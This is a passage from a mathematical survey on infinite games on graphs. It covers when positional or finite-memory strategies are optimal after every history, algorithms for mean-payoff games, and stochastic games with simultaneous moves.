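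If a payoff lacks one of the properties, there is a graph where one player owns every vertex and needs memory to play optimally. If monotony fails, we build a vertex that the token can reach along x or along y, and from which the player can enter either M or N. A positional strategy always makes the same choice there, and that choice is wrong after one of the two approaches. If selectivity fails, the vertex with the round trips already gives such a graph. A payoff that allows positional optimal play in every one-player graph must therefore have both properties, so it is positionally determined in two-player graphs as well, a result called the one-player lift.

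For the mean payoff, the lift reduces the question to finding cycles. On a graph where Max controls every vertex, the long-run average of an infinite path is at most the highest average of any simple cycle reachable from its start. Max therefore finds the cycle with the highest average, sends the token to it along shortest paths from every vertex that can reach it, and keeps the token there. Max then removes all these vertices and repeats the process on the rest of the graph until no vertices are left. This gives one positional strategy that is optimal from every vertex. On a graph where Min controls every vertex, Min can do the same with the lowest-average cycles.

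The lift requires checking both kinds of one-player graph, those owned by Max and those owned by Min. Suppose the labels are a and b, and Max wins if the word is eventually periodic or if, after some finite prefix, it consists only of the pairs aa and bb. On a finite graph owned by Max, every positional strategy ends in a cycle and therefore wins. Now suppose Min owns one vertex and Max another, with an a-edge and a b-edge from each to the other. Max can win by copying Min's last letter, but this requires memory. If Max always answers with a, Min can choose b in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a otherwise. The word is then not eventually periodic, and isolated b's keep appearing, so Max loses. Always answering with b fails in the same way. Checking Min's one-player graphs exposes the failure. On a single vertex with an a-loop and a b-loop, Min can win, but not by repeating one loop forever,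 because that produces a periodic word.

### Continuous payoffs

The criterion is much simpler for continuous payoffs. Kozachinskiy proves that a continuous payoff is positionally determined exactly when it is prefix-monotone. A payoff φ is prefix-monotone if there are no infinite words α and β and finite words x and y such that φ(xα) > φ(xβ) and φ(yα) < φ(yβ). This means that changing the finite prefix never reverses the ranking of two infinite continuations.

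The discounted sum is prefix-monotone, but its absolute value is not when weights can be negative. After a first weight of 1, Max prefers a future of 1s to a future of −1s, and after a first weight of −1, the reverse. The theorem requires continuity because prefix-monotonicity alone does not guarantee optimal play without memory. For example, the payoff under which Max wins if both a and b occur infinitely often is prefix-independent and therefore prefix-monotone, but Max needs memory to play optimally.

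To show that prefix-monotonicity is necessary, suppose a continuous payoff is strictly higher for α than for β after the prefix x, but strictly lower after the prefix y. Because the payoff is continuous, we can replace α and β by words that eventually repeat a finite block and keep both strict inequalities. We can then build a finite graph in which a path spelling x and a path spelling y meet at a vertex where Max chooses between a path spelling α and one spelling β. A positional strategy makes the same choice whichever path led to the vertex, so it is suboptimal from one of the two starting points.

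For the converse, Kozachinskiy gives three proofs, and the shortest of them goes through the fairly mixing condition. Since ties can break the order property, as in the example with threshold 5/4, we first replace φ by a payoff that has no such ties. Let there be k labels, and let

ψ(α) = sum over all finite words w of φ(wα)/(2k)^|w|,

where |w| is the length of w. The series converges because a continuous payoff on words over finitely many labels is bounded, and ψ is again continuous.

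Prefix-monotonicity means that, for fixed α and β, the differences φ(wα) − φ(wβ) never have opposite signs as w varies. If ψ(α) ≤ ψ(β), then φ(wα) ≤ φ(wβ) for every w, since otherwise one difference would be positive and the rest at least 0, making ψ(α) > ψ(β). When w is empty, this gives φ(α) ≤ φ(β), so φ is a non-decreasing function of ψ. When w = vu, it gives φ(vuα) ≤ φ(vuβ) for every v, so ψ(uα) ≤ ψ(uβ) and ψ has the order property.

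To prove repetition, suppose ψ(α) ≤ ψ(uα). By the order property, we can repeatedly prepend u to both sequences, which gives ψ(α) ≤ ψ(uα) ≤ ψ(uuα) ≤ …. By continuity, these values converge to ψ(uuu…), so ψ(uα) lies between ψ(α) and ψ(uuu…). If ψ(α) ≥ ψ(uα), the inequalities reverse and the conclusion is the same.

For shuffling, applying repetition n times shows that the payoff of the word u₀u₁…uₙ₋₁uₙuₙuₙ… lies between the infimum and the supremum of ψ(uᵢuᵢuᵢ…) over all i. As n grows, these words converge to u₀u₁u₂…, so by continuity its payoff has the same bounds. Hence ψ is fairly mixing and positionally determined, and so is φ, because it is a non-decreasing function of ψ.

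Kozachinskiy's other two proofs generalise methods for discounted games. One solves the equations between the values of neighbouring vertices, as in the discounted game of the section on continuity, and the other starts with a positional strategy and improves it step by step. The proof by equations also leads to a description of all continuous positionally determined payoffs, which are in a sense generalised discounted sums. In a multi-discounted payoff, putting the label a in front of a word with payoff x gives a word with payoff w + λx, where w and λ depend on a. In the general case, the new payoff can be a curved function of x.

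### From every vertex to every history

If the payoff is prefix-independent, a positional strategy that is optimal from every vertex is also subgame-optimal, as the first section showed. This can fail for other payoffs, as in the weak parity example. But if the payoff is positionally determined, there is always a positional strategy that is subgame-optimal.

**Theorem.** If a payoff is positionally determined, then in every finite graph Max has one positional strategy that is optimal after every history.

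Suppose that some finite graph G has no such strategy. Max has only finitely many positional strategies in G, and for each such strategy σ there is a history h(σ) after which σ is not optimal. For every σ, we attach to G a new path that has the same label sequence as h(σ) and ends at the last vertex of h(σ). Each new vertex has one outgoing edge, so it does not matter who owns it, and no edge leads from G back to the new vertices. The larger graph is finite, so Max has a positional strategy there that is optimal from every vertex, including the starts of all the new paths. On G, this strategy is one of the original strategies, say σ.

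If the token starts at the beginning of the path for h(σ), it has to follow the path into G. From there, the players have the same choices and payoffs as in G after the history h(σ). The value at the start of the path is therefore aVal(h(σ)), and σ attains it. But then σ is optimal after h(σ), which contradicts the choice of that history.

In the weak parity example, the positional strategy that chose the loop of 0s at v lost after Min's move along the edge of colour 3. If we add a path of colour 3 leading to v, that strategy is no longer optimal from every vertex, because only the loop of 4s wins from the start of the path. The theorem guarantees that some positional strategy is subgame-optimal, but others may be optimal from every vertex without being optimal after every history.

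The proof needs the payoff to be positionally determined on all finite graphs, not just on G. For example, suppose Max wins if both a and b occur in the play. Min owns a vertex m with a loop labelled c and two edges to a vertex v, one labelled a and one labelled b. At v, Max chooses between a path labelled only with a's and one labelled only with b's. From m, Min can loop forever, and from v, Max can produce only one of the two letters. The value is therefore 0 at every vertex, and every strategy is optimal from every vertex. But if Min moves to v along the edge a, Max has to choose the b path, and if Min takes the edge b, Max has to choose the a path, so no positional strategy is optimal after both moves.

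The proof also needs one strategy that is optimal from every start, since different attached paths could otherwise require different strategies on G. Some definitions require less. *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (Berthon and Le Roux, 2026) allows a different positional winning strategy for each starting vertex, which makes no difference for its prefix-independent win/lose conditions. To see why, list the vertices from which Max can win as v₁, …, vₖ, with positional winning strategies σ₁, …, σₖ, and let Rᵢ be the set of vertices that the token can reach from vᵢ when Max follows σᵢ. At each vertex, Max uses the σᵢ with the smallest i for which Rᵢ contains the vertex. Following σᵢ keeps the token in Rᵢ, so this index never increases during a play. Eventually it stays the same, and from then on Max follows a single winning strategy.

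Every payoff in the first section's table is positionally determined, so each player has a positional subgame-optimal strategy in all these games. This is stronger than the previous section's conclusion, where the switching strategy might have used memory. The theorem holds for Max whenever Max has, in every finite graph, a positional strategy that is optimal from every vertex, even if Min needs memory.

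### Colours on vertices, and infinite graphs

Far fewer payoffs allow positional play on infinite graphs. Thomas Colcombet and Damian Niwiński proved in 2006 that if a prefix-independent win/lose condition on edge colours allows positional winning strategies on all finite and infinite graphs, then it is a parity condition for some assignment of numbers to the colours.

The condition that the mean payoff is at least 0 allows positional play on finite graphs but not on all infinite ones. Suppose Max owns a vertex with infinitely many cycles through it, where the nth cycle has n − 1 edges of weight 0 and one edge of weight −1. A positional strategy repeats one cycle forever and gets an average of −1/n, so it loses. If Max takes the cycles in order, the first n cycles have total weight −n and n(n + 1)/2 edges, so the average is −2/(n + 1), which tends to 0. Max wins this way, but winning requires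 unbounded memory. The attached-path argument also requires a finite graph, because an infinite graph can have infinitely many positional strategies.

Berthon and Le Roux study the same question for games with colours on the vertices. Such a game is a special edge-coloured game in which all edges out of a vertex have the same colour. Since this leaves fewer games to consider, more winning conditions can allow optimal play without memory. For example, let Max win if the colours a and b eventually alternate forever. On a single vertex with an edge-coloured a-loop and b-loop, Max has to remember which loop comes next. If the colours are on the vertices, the current vertex shows the last colour, so Max can move from a to b and from b to a without memory.

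Berthon and Le Roux prove that, for finitely many colours, the prefix-independent conditions that allow positional play on all vertex-coloured graphs are exactly the parity conditions on pairs of colours. Such a condition assigns a number to every ordered pair of successive colours, and Max wins if the greatest number that occurs infinitely often is even. In the example, the pairs ab and ba get 0, while aa and bb get 1. These conditions allow positional play because, if we label each edge with the number of its colour pair, we get an ordinary parity game on the same graph.

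The harder direction uses only hub-cycle graphs. These are one-player graphs in which every vertex can reach every other and at most one vertex, the hub, has more than one outgoing edge. If a condition allows positional play on all vertex-coloured hub-cycle graphs, it is a parity condition on pairs and therefore allows positional play on all vertex-coloured two-player graphs.

One step of the proof starts with infinitely many finite words that all begin with the colour a, each of which makes Max win if it repeats forever. The proof then builds a graph that belongs to Min, with a hub of colour a and one cycle for each word. A positional strategy for Min repeats one word forever, so it loses. Since the condition allows positional play, Min has no winning strategy, so Max also wins if Min runs through the words in any order. A finite graph has no room for infinitely many such cycles, and if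 the condition allows positional play only on finite graphs, the conclusion can fail, as it does for the mean-payoff condition. The equivalence also requires finitely many colours, since Berthon and Le Roux give a counterexample with infinitely many.

### The cost of computing the values

If the value of a mean-payoff game is at least μ, an optimal positional strategy for Max is a short proof of this. To check the proof, we delete Max's other edges and verify in polynomial time that Min cannot reach a cycle with an average below μ. If the value is less than μ, an optimal positional strategy for Min proves it in the same way. Deciding whether the value is at least μ is therefore in both NP and coNP. The value is the average of a simple cycle, so it is a fraction whose denominator is at most the number of vertices, and we can find it exactly by trying different thresholds. Parity games reduce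 to mean-payoff games on the same graph. If there are n vertices, we replace each colour p by the weight (−n)^p, and a simple cycle then has a positive sum exactly when its greatest colour is even.

Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson asked in 1996 whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time, and for three decades there was little progress on the worst case. Ohlmann wrote in March 2026 that nobody knew a deterministic algorithm that was even subexponential, or faster than exponential in the size of the graph. According to *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), Feodorov and Haslebacher then found the first one. In October 2026 OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Their running time is slightly more than polynomial, with an exponent that grows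 like a power of the logarithm of the input size. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives another way to solve these games, using the fixed points of maps that bring points closer together. Quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games had existed since 2017.

In November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) improved on the October bounds and answered Zwick and Paterson's question in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. Their algorithm computes the exact values and positional optimal strategies for both players, using a number of arithmetic operations that is polynomial in the size of the graph and does not depend on the weights. It chooses a discount factor so close to 1 that positional strategies which are optimal for the discounted sum are also optimal for the mean payoff. It then keeps one positional strategy for each player and changes both in rounds,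 and each round at least halves the gap between their guarantees. All possible gaps lie in polynomially many ranges of magnitude, so the gap reaches 0 after polynomially many rounds. The method also handles any fixed number of vertices where chance chooses the next edge, although the exponent of the polynomial grows quickly with that number.

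## How much memory can optimal play after every history need?

Optimal play after every history may need no memory, a finite amount, or an unbounded amount. It needs none for the positionally determined payoffs of the previous section. For many other payoffs a finite automaton is enough, and sometimes the same automaton works in every graph. But in some small graphs no finite automaton attains the value. In others, each history has some positional strategy that is optimal after it, but no finite automaton is optimal after all histories.

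We measure memory by the number of states of the automaton that carries out the strategy, or in bits, where m bits allow 2ᵐ states.

### A value that only unbounded memory attains

Max can play optimally for the mean payoff without memory, but can need memory if the token must also keep returning to a certain vertex. In the following game, based on an example of Le Roux and Pauly, Max owns two vertices, b and g. Vertex b has a loop of weight 1 and an edge of weight 0 to g. The only edge from g has weight 0 and leads back to b. The payoff is the mean payoff if the token visits g infinitely often, and 0 otherwise.

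If Max always loops p times at b before going to g, each round has p edges of weight 1 and two of weight 0, so the payoff is p/(p + 2). This approaches 1 as p grows but never reaches it. Max can get exactly 1 by looping once before the first trip to g, twice before the second, and so on. After n rounds, the share of edges with weight 0 is 4/(n + 5), which tends to 0. Because the payoff is prefix-independent, Max still gets 1 by continuing to lengthen the rounds after any history. So the value is 1 everywhere, and this strategy is subgame-optimal.

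A strategy with M states gets a payoff of at most (M − 1)/(M + 1). While the token stays at b, the next move depends only on the state of the automaton. If a state recurs during one stay, the automaton repeats itself, the token never leaves, and the payoff is 0. A stay that ends therefore has at most M − 1 loops, which gives the bound. Max needs 19 states to get 0.9 and 199 to get 0.99.

Le Roux and Pauly give a general criterion that explains this. Max has an optimal strategy with m bits exactly when m bits are enough for every threshold game that Max can win. If Max has such a strategy, it wins all these games. For the converse, a finite graph allows only finitely many strategies with m bits, so one of them has the largest guarantee. If that guarantee were below the value, Max could win the threshold game for some number in between, but not with m bits. In the game on b and g, Max can win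 the threshold game for every number below 1 with finite memory, but the number of memory states needed grows without bound as the threshold approaches 1.

If Max accepts a loss of ε, about 2/ε memory states are enough after every history. Le Roux and Pauly extend this to all combinations of mean payoff and parity by rounding the payoffs, as in the section on determinacy. Rounding leaves finitely many thresholds in each graph, so one memory bound covers them all.

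### Easy after each history, hard after all of them

In a second example, an optimal strategy is easy to carry out after every history, but it is hard to know which one to use. The token starts at a Min vertex labeled 0, where Min can loop or move to a Max vertex labeled 1. Max then moves to a vertex labeled 0 or to one labeled 1, and the token stays there.

Let n be the number of 0s before the first 1, and fix a set A of numbers, say the perfect squares. The right answer for Max is 0 if n is in A and 1 otherwise. The payoff is 2n + 1 if Max answers correctly and 2n if not. If Min loops forever, the payoff is ∞.

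After n zeros the value is 2n + 1. Min gains nothing by waiting, because one more 0 raises the payoff to at least 2n + 2 whatever Max answers. The positional strategy "always answer 0" is therefore optimal after n zeros if n is a square, and "always answer 1" is optimal otherwise. For example, Max should answer 0 after one 0 and get 3, and answer 1 after two 0s and get 5.

No finite-memory strategy gives the right answer every time. When an automaton with M states reads only 0s, its answers repeat with some period p ≤ M after at most M steps. Take a square q ≥ M whose next square is more than p away. If the automaton answers 0 after q zeros, it also answers 0 after q + p zeros, which is wrong. A subgame-optimal strategy exists, but it must count the zeros. The argument works for every set A that no finite automaton can recognise. If no algorithm can decide A, as with the set of code numbers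 of computer programs that eventually stop, not even a computer with unlimited memory can carry out the subgame-optimal strategy.

Optimality from the start needs much less memory. Le Roux and Pauly show that with this payoff, finite memory is enough in every finite graph. If Max can keep the token on vertices with label 0 forever, a positional strategy does so and gets ∞. Otherwise Min can force a 1 within as many moves as the graph has vertices. This bounds the payoffs that Max can guarantee, so only finitely many threshold games remain, and finite memory suffices for each.

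### When an automaton can tell which strategy is optimal

Le Roux and Pauly call optimality regular for Max if, for every finite-memory strategy of Max, some finite automaton can read any history and decide whether the strategy is optimal after that history. The example with the squares lacks this property, because an automaton that decided when "always answer 0" is optimal would also recognise the squares, which no finite automaton can do.

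Most familiar payoffs have the property because their residual games fall into finitely many kinds. Suppose a finite automaton reads histories, and whenever two histories end at the same vertex and lead to the same state, a player ranks their common continuations in the same way. Le Roux and Pauly call such preferences "automatic-piecewise prefix-linear", and each combination of a vertex and a state is a piece. They define optimality only in terms of how plays are ranked, so whether a finite-memory strategy is optimal after a history depends only on the piece and the strategy's memory state. A finite automaton can track both.

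For mean payoff, parity and discounted sum, the pieces are the vertices, because no history changes the ranking of continuations. For reachability, the automaton needs two states to record whether the token has visited the target. For Inf, it records the smallest weight so far, so in the first section's example with the 4s and 1s, smallest weights of 3 and 1 lead to different pieces.

Energy games without an upper limit are an exception. Edge weights add to a running sum, and the payoff is the lowest level the sum reaches. Suppose Min first raises and lowers the sum by 1 as often as Min likes, then moves the token to a vertex of Max. Max can take a loop of weight +1 or leave by an edge of weight −1, after which the sum stays constant. If the sum is above its lowest level so far, leaving at once does not lower the payoff. If it is at its lowest level, leaving at once sets a new low, so Max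 should loop first.

Whether leaving at once is optimal depends on whether the sum is at its lowest level so far. If Min raises the sum i times from 0 and then lowers it j ≤ i times, it is at its lowest level exactly when i = j, and no finite automaton can compare two unbounded numbers. Le Roux and Pauly therefore cap the energy, and the player loses any surplus. With E possible levels and n vertices, there are at most nE² pieces, one for each combination of vertex, current level and lowest level.

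The same game without an upper limit shows that Max can play well with little memory even when optimality is not regular. Looping forever is a positional strategy, and it is subgame-optimal because it never lowers the sum. Le Roux and Pauly show the same with a variant of the game with the squares, in which answering 0 after n zeros has payoff 2n + 1 if n is in the set and 2n otherwise, and answering 1 always has payoff 2n. Answering 0 is then optimal after every history, but an automaton that could tell when answering 1 is optimal would again recognise the set. So regularity is sufficient together with the other conditions of the switching theorem, but it is not necessary.

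In practice it is often enough to compare two plays at a time. Le Roux and Pauly show that optimality is regular if the threshold games after all histories need only bounded memory in each graph and if, for any two continuations p and q that each end in a repeated cycle, a finite automaton can recognise the histories after which q is better than p. Their proof uses the fact that Min has a finite list of best replies to any finite-memory strategy, so the strategy's worst continuation after a history is one of finitely many plays. The same holds for the strategies that compete with it, so deciding whether the strategy is optimal takes only finitely many comparisons.

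The test with pairs of plays also covers combinations of preferences. Suppose Max cares first about the mean payoff and uses a reachability condition only to break ties. No numerical payoff expresses this ranking, because every average x between 0 and 1 would need its own gap between "x without the target" and "x with the target", and the real line has room for only countably many disjoint gaps. Each preference passes the test, so the combination does too. In its threshold games, Max needs at most one bit, to record whether he is still heading for the target or already playing only for the average, and Min needs no memory.

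### The cost of switching

When optimality is regular, we can count the memory the switching strategy needs. Suppose Max has k strategies with T bits of memory each, and at least one of them is optimal after each history. Suppose also that for each strategy, an automaton with D bits of memory decides after which histories it is optimal. The switching strategy has to keep track of the following:

- Which of the k strategies Max is following takes log k bits.
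- The current states of all k strategies take kT bits. Max has to run every strategy on the whole history, because a strategy that Max adopts later must then be in the state to which the history leads.
- The states of the k deciding automata take kD bits.

The total is kD + kT + log k bits, with logarithms to base 2. This is the bound of Le Roux and Pauly.

For many payoffs, Max needs far less memory. Suppose the residual games fall into pieces, and for each piece Max has a strategy that is optimal when started afresh after any history in that piece. Then Max can start each strategy when switching to it, without running the others in advance. Max only needs to remember the piece, the index of the current strategy and that strategy's state. The earlier proof that switching works still applies whenever the value can rise only finitely often.

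For games that combine a parity condition with energy that has an upper limit, Le Roux and Pauly use one strategy for each of the k = nE² pieces, with D = log nE² and T = 2 log E. With 10 vertices and 10 energy levels, the formula gives about 16,600 bits, while starting each strategy afresh takes about 27 bits (10 for the piece, 10 for the index and 7 for the state).

### Memory that does not depend on the graph

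For some payoffs, a single automaton provides enough memory in every graph. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues, 2020) studies memory skeletons, which are automata that change state according to the edge colours they read but do not choose moves. A strategy based on a skeleton adds a rule that chooses an edge for each state and vertex. This amounts to a positional strategy on a larger graph, in which each vertex also records the skeleton's state.

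Suppose Max wins if both colours a and b occur. This payoff has neither of the two properties in Gimbert and Zielonka's characterisation. Monotony fails because a future of only b's is better for Max than a future of only a's after the past a, but worse after the past b. Selectivity fails because, at a vertex with an a-loop and a b-loop, Max wins by taking both loops but loses by repeating only one.

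Bouyer and colleagues weaken both properties relative to a skeleton. Monotony modulo a skeleton compares only pasts that lead the skeleton to the same state. Selectivity modulo a skeleton mixes only round trips that return the skeleton to the state in which they began. Bouyer and colleagues prove that a skeleton provides enough memory for both players in every finite graph exactly when the payoff has both weakened properties for Max and for Min.

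In the example with a and b, a skeleton that records whether a has occurred restores monotony. Until a occurs, a future without an a loses whatever the past, so no two pasts rank futures in opposite ways. Selectivity needs a skeleton that records whether at least one of the colours has occurred. Together, the two skeletons have three reachable states (neither colour has occurred, only b has, or a has), and no skeleton with two states is enough. The third state does not need to record whether b has also occurred, because if it has, Max has already won and can move anywhere.

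The characterisation does not give a method for finding a skeleton, but the one-player lift can help. If one skeleton is enough for Max in every graph that Max owns, and another is enough for Min in every graph that Min owns, then running both side by side is enough for both players in all two-player graphs.

Bouyer and colleagues require strategies to be optimal from every vertex, but not after every history. The path argument in the previous section extends their result to every history.

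**Theorem.** If, in every finite graph, a skeleton gives Max a strategy that is optimal from every vertex, then in every finite graph it also gives Max a subgame-optimal strategy.

The proof is the same as before, with strategies based on the skeleton in place of positional ones. A given graph has only finitely many such strategies, so we can list them and, for each one, attach a path for a history at which it fails. When the token enters the graph along this path, the skeleton has read the colours of that history, so it is in the same state as after the history, and the strategy continues the same way.

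The proof fails if the memory may grow with the graph, because the larger graph can then require a strategy outside the original list. This happens in the game with the squares. If we attach paths with 1, 2, 3, …, N zeros that lead to Max's vertex, Max has to tell which of these numbers are squares to play optimally from every start. Finite memory is enough for each N, but the number of memory states needed grows with N.

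### Several targets

The example with two colours is a generalised reachability game, in which Max must visit each of k target sets, in any order. Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalised Reachability Games* that, to win from the start, Max needs exactly 2ᵏ − 1 memory states in the worst case, and Min needs exactly as many as there are ways to choose ⌊k/2⌋ of the k targets.

| Targets | States for Max | States for Min |
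|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 184,756 |

Max needs one memory state for each set of targets that the token may have visited, except the full set, since Max has then won. This memory is also enough for a subgame-optimal strategy. In the graph that records the visited targets, Max plays an ordinary reachability game, and one positional strategy wins from every position from which Max can win. So Max needs no more memory to play optimally after every history than to win from the start.

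Min needs fewer states because a strategy that wins for Min when the token has visited the targets in S also wins when it has visited only some of them. At each vertex, Min therefore needs a strategy only for the maximal sets S from which Min can still win. None of these sets contains another, so by a theorem Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, there are at most as many of them as there are ways to choose ⌊k/2⌋ of the k targets.

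This saving requires Min to have been in a winning position from the start. A strategy that is optimal after every history must also handle histories in which Max could have won but made a mistake. Tracking all visited targets is enough, so the number of memory states Min needs to play optimally after every history lies between the values in the table's two columns.

### Why one-player graphs no longer settle the question

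The one-player lift fails if the memory must be finite but its size may depend on the graph. Bouyer and colleagues show this with a game on integer weights that Max wins if the running sum tends to infinity or equals 0 infinitely often.

When one player owns every vertex, finite memory is enough. If that player is Max and can reach a cycle with a positive sum, repeating the cycle wins. Otherwise, the running sum in a winning play is 0 infinitely often. The play therefore crosses some edge twice with running sum 0 both times, and Max can repeat the stretch in between forever. If the player is Min and can reach a cycle with a negative sum, repeating the cycle wins. If Min can't reach such a cycle but can still win, Min can repeat a cycle of sum 0 along which the running sum never equals 0.

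Now suppose Max owns a vertex s₁ with a loop of weight −1 and Min owns a vertex s₂ with a loop of weight 1, with edges of weight 0 between them in both directions. The token starts at s₁. Max wins by looping at s₁ until the sum is 0 and then moving to s₂. If Min always returns to s₁, the sum equals 0 infinitely often, and if Min stays at s₂ forever, the sum tends to infinity.

Suppose Max uses a strategy with M states. At s₁, Max either loops forever, so the sum tends to −∞ and Max loses, or loops at most M − 1 times before leaving. If Max always leaves, Min first raises the sum to M. Whenever Max then lowers it by r, Min raises it by r before returning to s₁. From then on the sum stays between 1 and M, so it neither tends to infinity nor returns to 0, and Min wins.

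In a one-player graph, the paths leading to a given choice are part of the graph, so a fixed amount of memory can distinguish the ones that matter. But in a two-player graph, the opponent can use a cycle to produce infinitely many different histories. Skeletons avoid this problem because the same finite set of states must work for all graphs, including those with very long attached paths.

Max's winning strategy needs infinitely many states, but a program could carry it out with a single counter for the running sum. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that counting automaton states can make a strategy look more complicated than it is. In one of his examples, the sum of the weights must never become negative and the token must cross a certain edge infinitely often. To win, Max has to loop N times before each crossing. An automaton needs N + 1 states for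 this, while an engineer would use a counter. Counters are also enough for the growing rounds in the game on b and g, where Max needs one for the length of the current round and one for the loops so far.

### Preferences given by automata

Recent work uses automata to specify the preferences themselves. The basic tool is a parity automaton, a finite automaton that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if the colours of the states it visits satisfy the parity condition. A set of plays is ω-regular if a parity automaton recognises it.

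In the simplest case, the payoff takes finitely many values p₁ < p₂ < … < pₘ, and the plays with each payoff form an ω-regular set. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues study preferences of this type, which they call ω-recognizable, without requiring the values to be ordered. If they are ordered, a finite memory that does not depend on the graph is always enough for subgame-optimality.

For each threshold p₂, …, pₘ, a deterministic parity automaton recognises the plays with at least that payoff, and a skeleton can run all these automata in parallel. In the product of the game graph and the skeleton, each threshold game is a parity game. Max therefore has, for each threshold, a single positional strategy that wins from every position where Max can guarantee at least that payoff. At each position, Max uses the strategy for the current value. This is a form of the switching strategy, and it is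 subgame-optimal because the value can rise only finitely often. The skeleton's number of states is at most the product of the sizes of the m − 1 automata.

Randour reports that, conversely, a win/lose condition is ω-regular if finite memory that depends only on the colours is enough on every infinite graph.

*Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2025) uses a parity automaton to compare two plays. The automaton reads one vertex of each play at a time and accepts the pair if the second play is better. This works for payoffs with infinitely many values, such as the number of steps to a target, and for the discounted sum if the weights are integers and the discount factor λ is 1/d for an integer d. For the discounted sum, the automaton stores the difference between the two sums so far, multiplied by d at every step. This difference is always an integer, and once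 it exceeds a certain bound the remaining weights cannot reverse it, so finitely many states are enough. In general, no such automaton exists for the mean payoff, because the difference between the totals can grow without bound while the averages stay equal.

In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) study how much memory Max needs when preferences are ω-automatic. Because they do not require the preference to be an order, they replace the numerical value with the set of all plays that Max can guarantee an improvement on. An optimal strategy guarantees an improvement on every play in this set.

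Max needs little memory to improve on one given play. If the play is a lasso, meaning that it ends in a repeated cycle, and Max can guarantee an improvement on it, then a strategy with |𝒜| · ℓ states is enough, where |𝒜| is the number of states of the automaton that compares plays and ℓ is the length of the lasso. Max may need more memory if the play must first be found, because the shortest suitable lasso may be long. If one exists, there is one of at most exponential length in the size of the game, so exponential memory is enough.

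An optimal strategy need not exist, for example if Max prefers to reach a target as late as possible but must reach it eventually, as in the game 𝒜 of the section on determinacy. If an optimal strategy exists, there is one with finite memory of at most doubly exponential size. The best known algorithm for deciding whether one exists takes doubly exponential time.

These results also hold after any history. When the automaton compares two continuations of the same history, it first reads that history on both sides and ends in one of its |𝒜| states. There are therefore at most |𝒜| different preferences at each vertex, even if infinitely many histories lead there. If Max has an optimal strategy after a given history, Max also has an optimal one with finite memory.

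But there may still be no single strategy for all histories, as in the earlier game on the cycle x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. An automaton can compare plays in that game because two plays from the same vertex agree until one of them leaves the cycle. The automaton then only has to check whether the other play visits another vertex of Min and whether it ever leaves the cycle.

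## What changes when moves are simultaneous or partly random?

In the games so far, the two players' strategies together determine a single play. If the players choose at the same time, or if chance sometimes moves the token, the strategies may determine only the probabilities of different plays, so Max compares expected payoffs. Under these rules, even a win/lose game with one undecided vertex can have a value that no strategy attains. Max can still come within any ε > 0 of the value after every history.

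### Expected payoffs

At each vertex, Max and Min now simultaneously pick one action each from finite sets, and the pair of actions determines the probability that the token moves to each vertex. Both players see the actions afterwards, so histories record them. The game is turn-based if only one player's action matters at each vertex. A strategy assigns to every history a mixed action, which is a probability distribution over actions. The guarantee aVal(h, σ) of Max's strategy σ is the infimum over Min's strategies of the expected payoff after h. In a win/lose game, the expected payoff is the probability that Max wins.

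Max randomises because Min has to choose without seeing Max's action. If each player picks heads or tails and Max wins when they match, any fixed choice by Max loses when Min picks the opposite, but tossing a fair coin guarantees Max a 1/2 chance of winning.

The one-step rule now uses a table for each history h, with a row for each action of Max, a column for each action of Min, and the expected value after the next move in each cell. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, both players have optimal mixed actions in this table, and these guarantee the same number, called the value of the table. If the payoff is bounded and Borel, the lower and upper values of the game are equal by Martin's 1998 determinacy theorem, and aVal(h) is the value of the table.

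When chance is involved, a payoff with finitely many values no longer ensures a best guarantee, because the probability of winning can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose Max can loop at a vertex any number of times before moving to a vertex where chance tosses a coin forever. If Max leaves after n loops, Max wins when at least one of the first n tosses shows tails, which has probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If Max never leaves, Max loses. The value is 1, but no strategy attains it, even though only Max makes choices and the payoff has only two values.

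Prefix-independence removes the problem if the game is turn-based. Gimbert and Horn (2008), in *Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Tail Winning Conditions*, proved that both players have optimal strategies in every finite turn-based game with chance and a prefix-independent win/lose condition. Gimbert and Kelmendi (2018), in *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, proved that Max needs neither memory nor randomisation if the numerical payoff is prefix-independent and shuffling two plays together never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two. Parity, LimSup and the limit superior version of the mean payoff meet both conditions. Under these conditions, Max's positional strategy is also subgame-optimal.

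### The hide-or-run game

Simultaneous moves complicate even reachability games. In one example, Max is hiding behind a bush and wants to get home without being hit by Min's only snowball. In each round, Max hides or runs while Min waits or throws.

| | Min waits | Min throws |
|---|---|---|
| Max hides | another round | Max gets home |
| Max runs | Max gets home | the snowball hits Max |

If Min throws while Max is hiding, the snowball is gone and Max can walk home. Max loses by being hit or by hiding forever. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2022) traces the game to a 1981 paper by Kumar and Shiau.

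Suppose Max runs with probability ε in every round. If Min never throws, Max eventually runs and gets home with probability 1. If Min throws in some round, Max is running in that round with probability ε, so the snowball hits Max with probability at most ε. Max therefore guarantees 1 − ε, and the value is 1. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, calculate the exact probability when Min throws with probability x in every round. Max then wins with probability

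1 − xε/(ε + x(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.1, this is about 0.95 if Min throws with probability 0.1, and 0.9 if Min throws at once.

No strategy guarantees that Max wins with probability 1. If Max never runs, Min waits forever and Max never gets home. Otherwise there is a first round in which Max runs with some probability p > 0. If Min waits until that round and then throws, Max loses with probability p.

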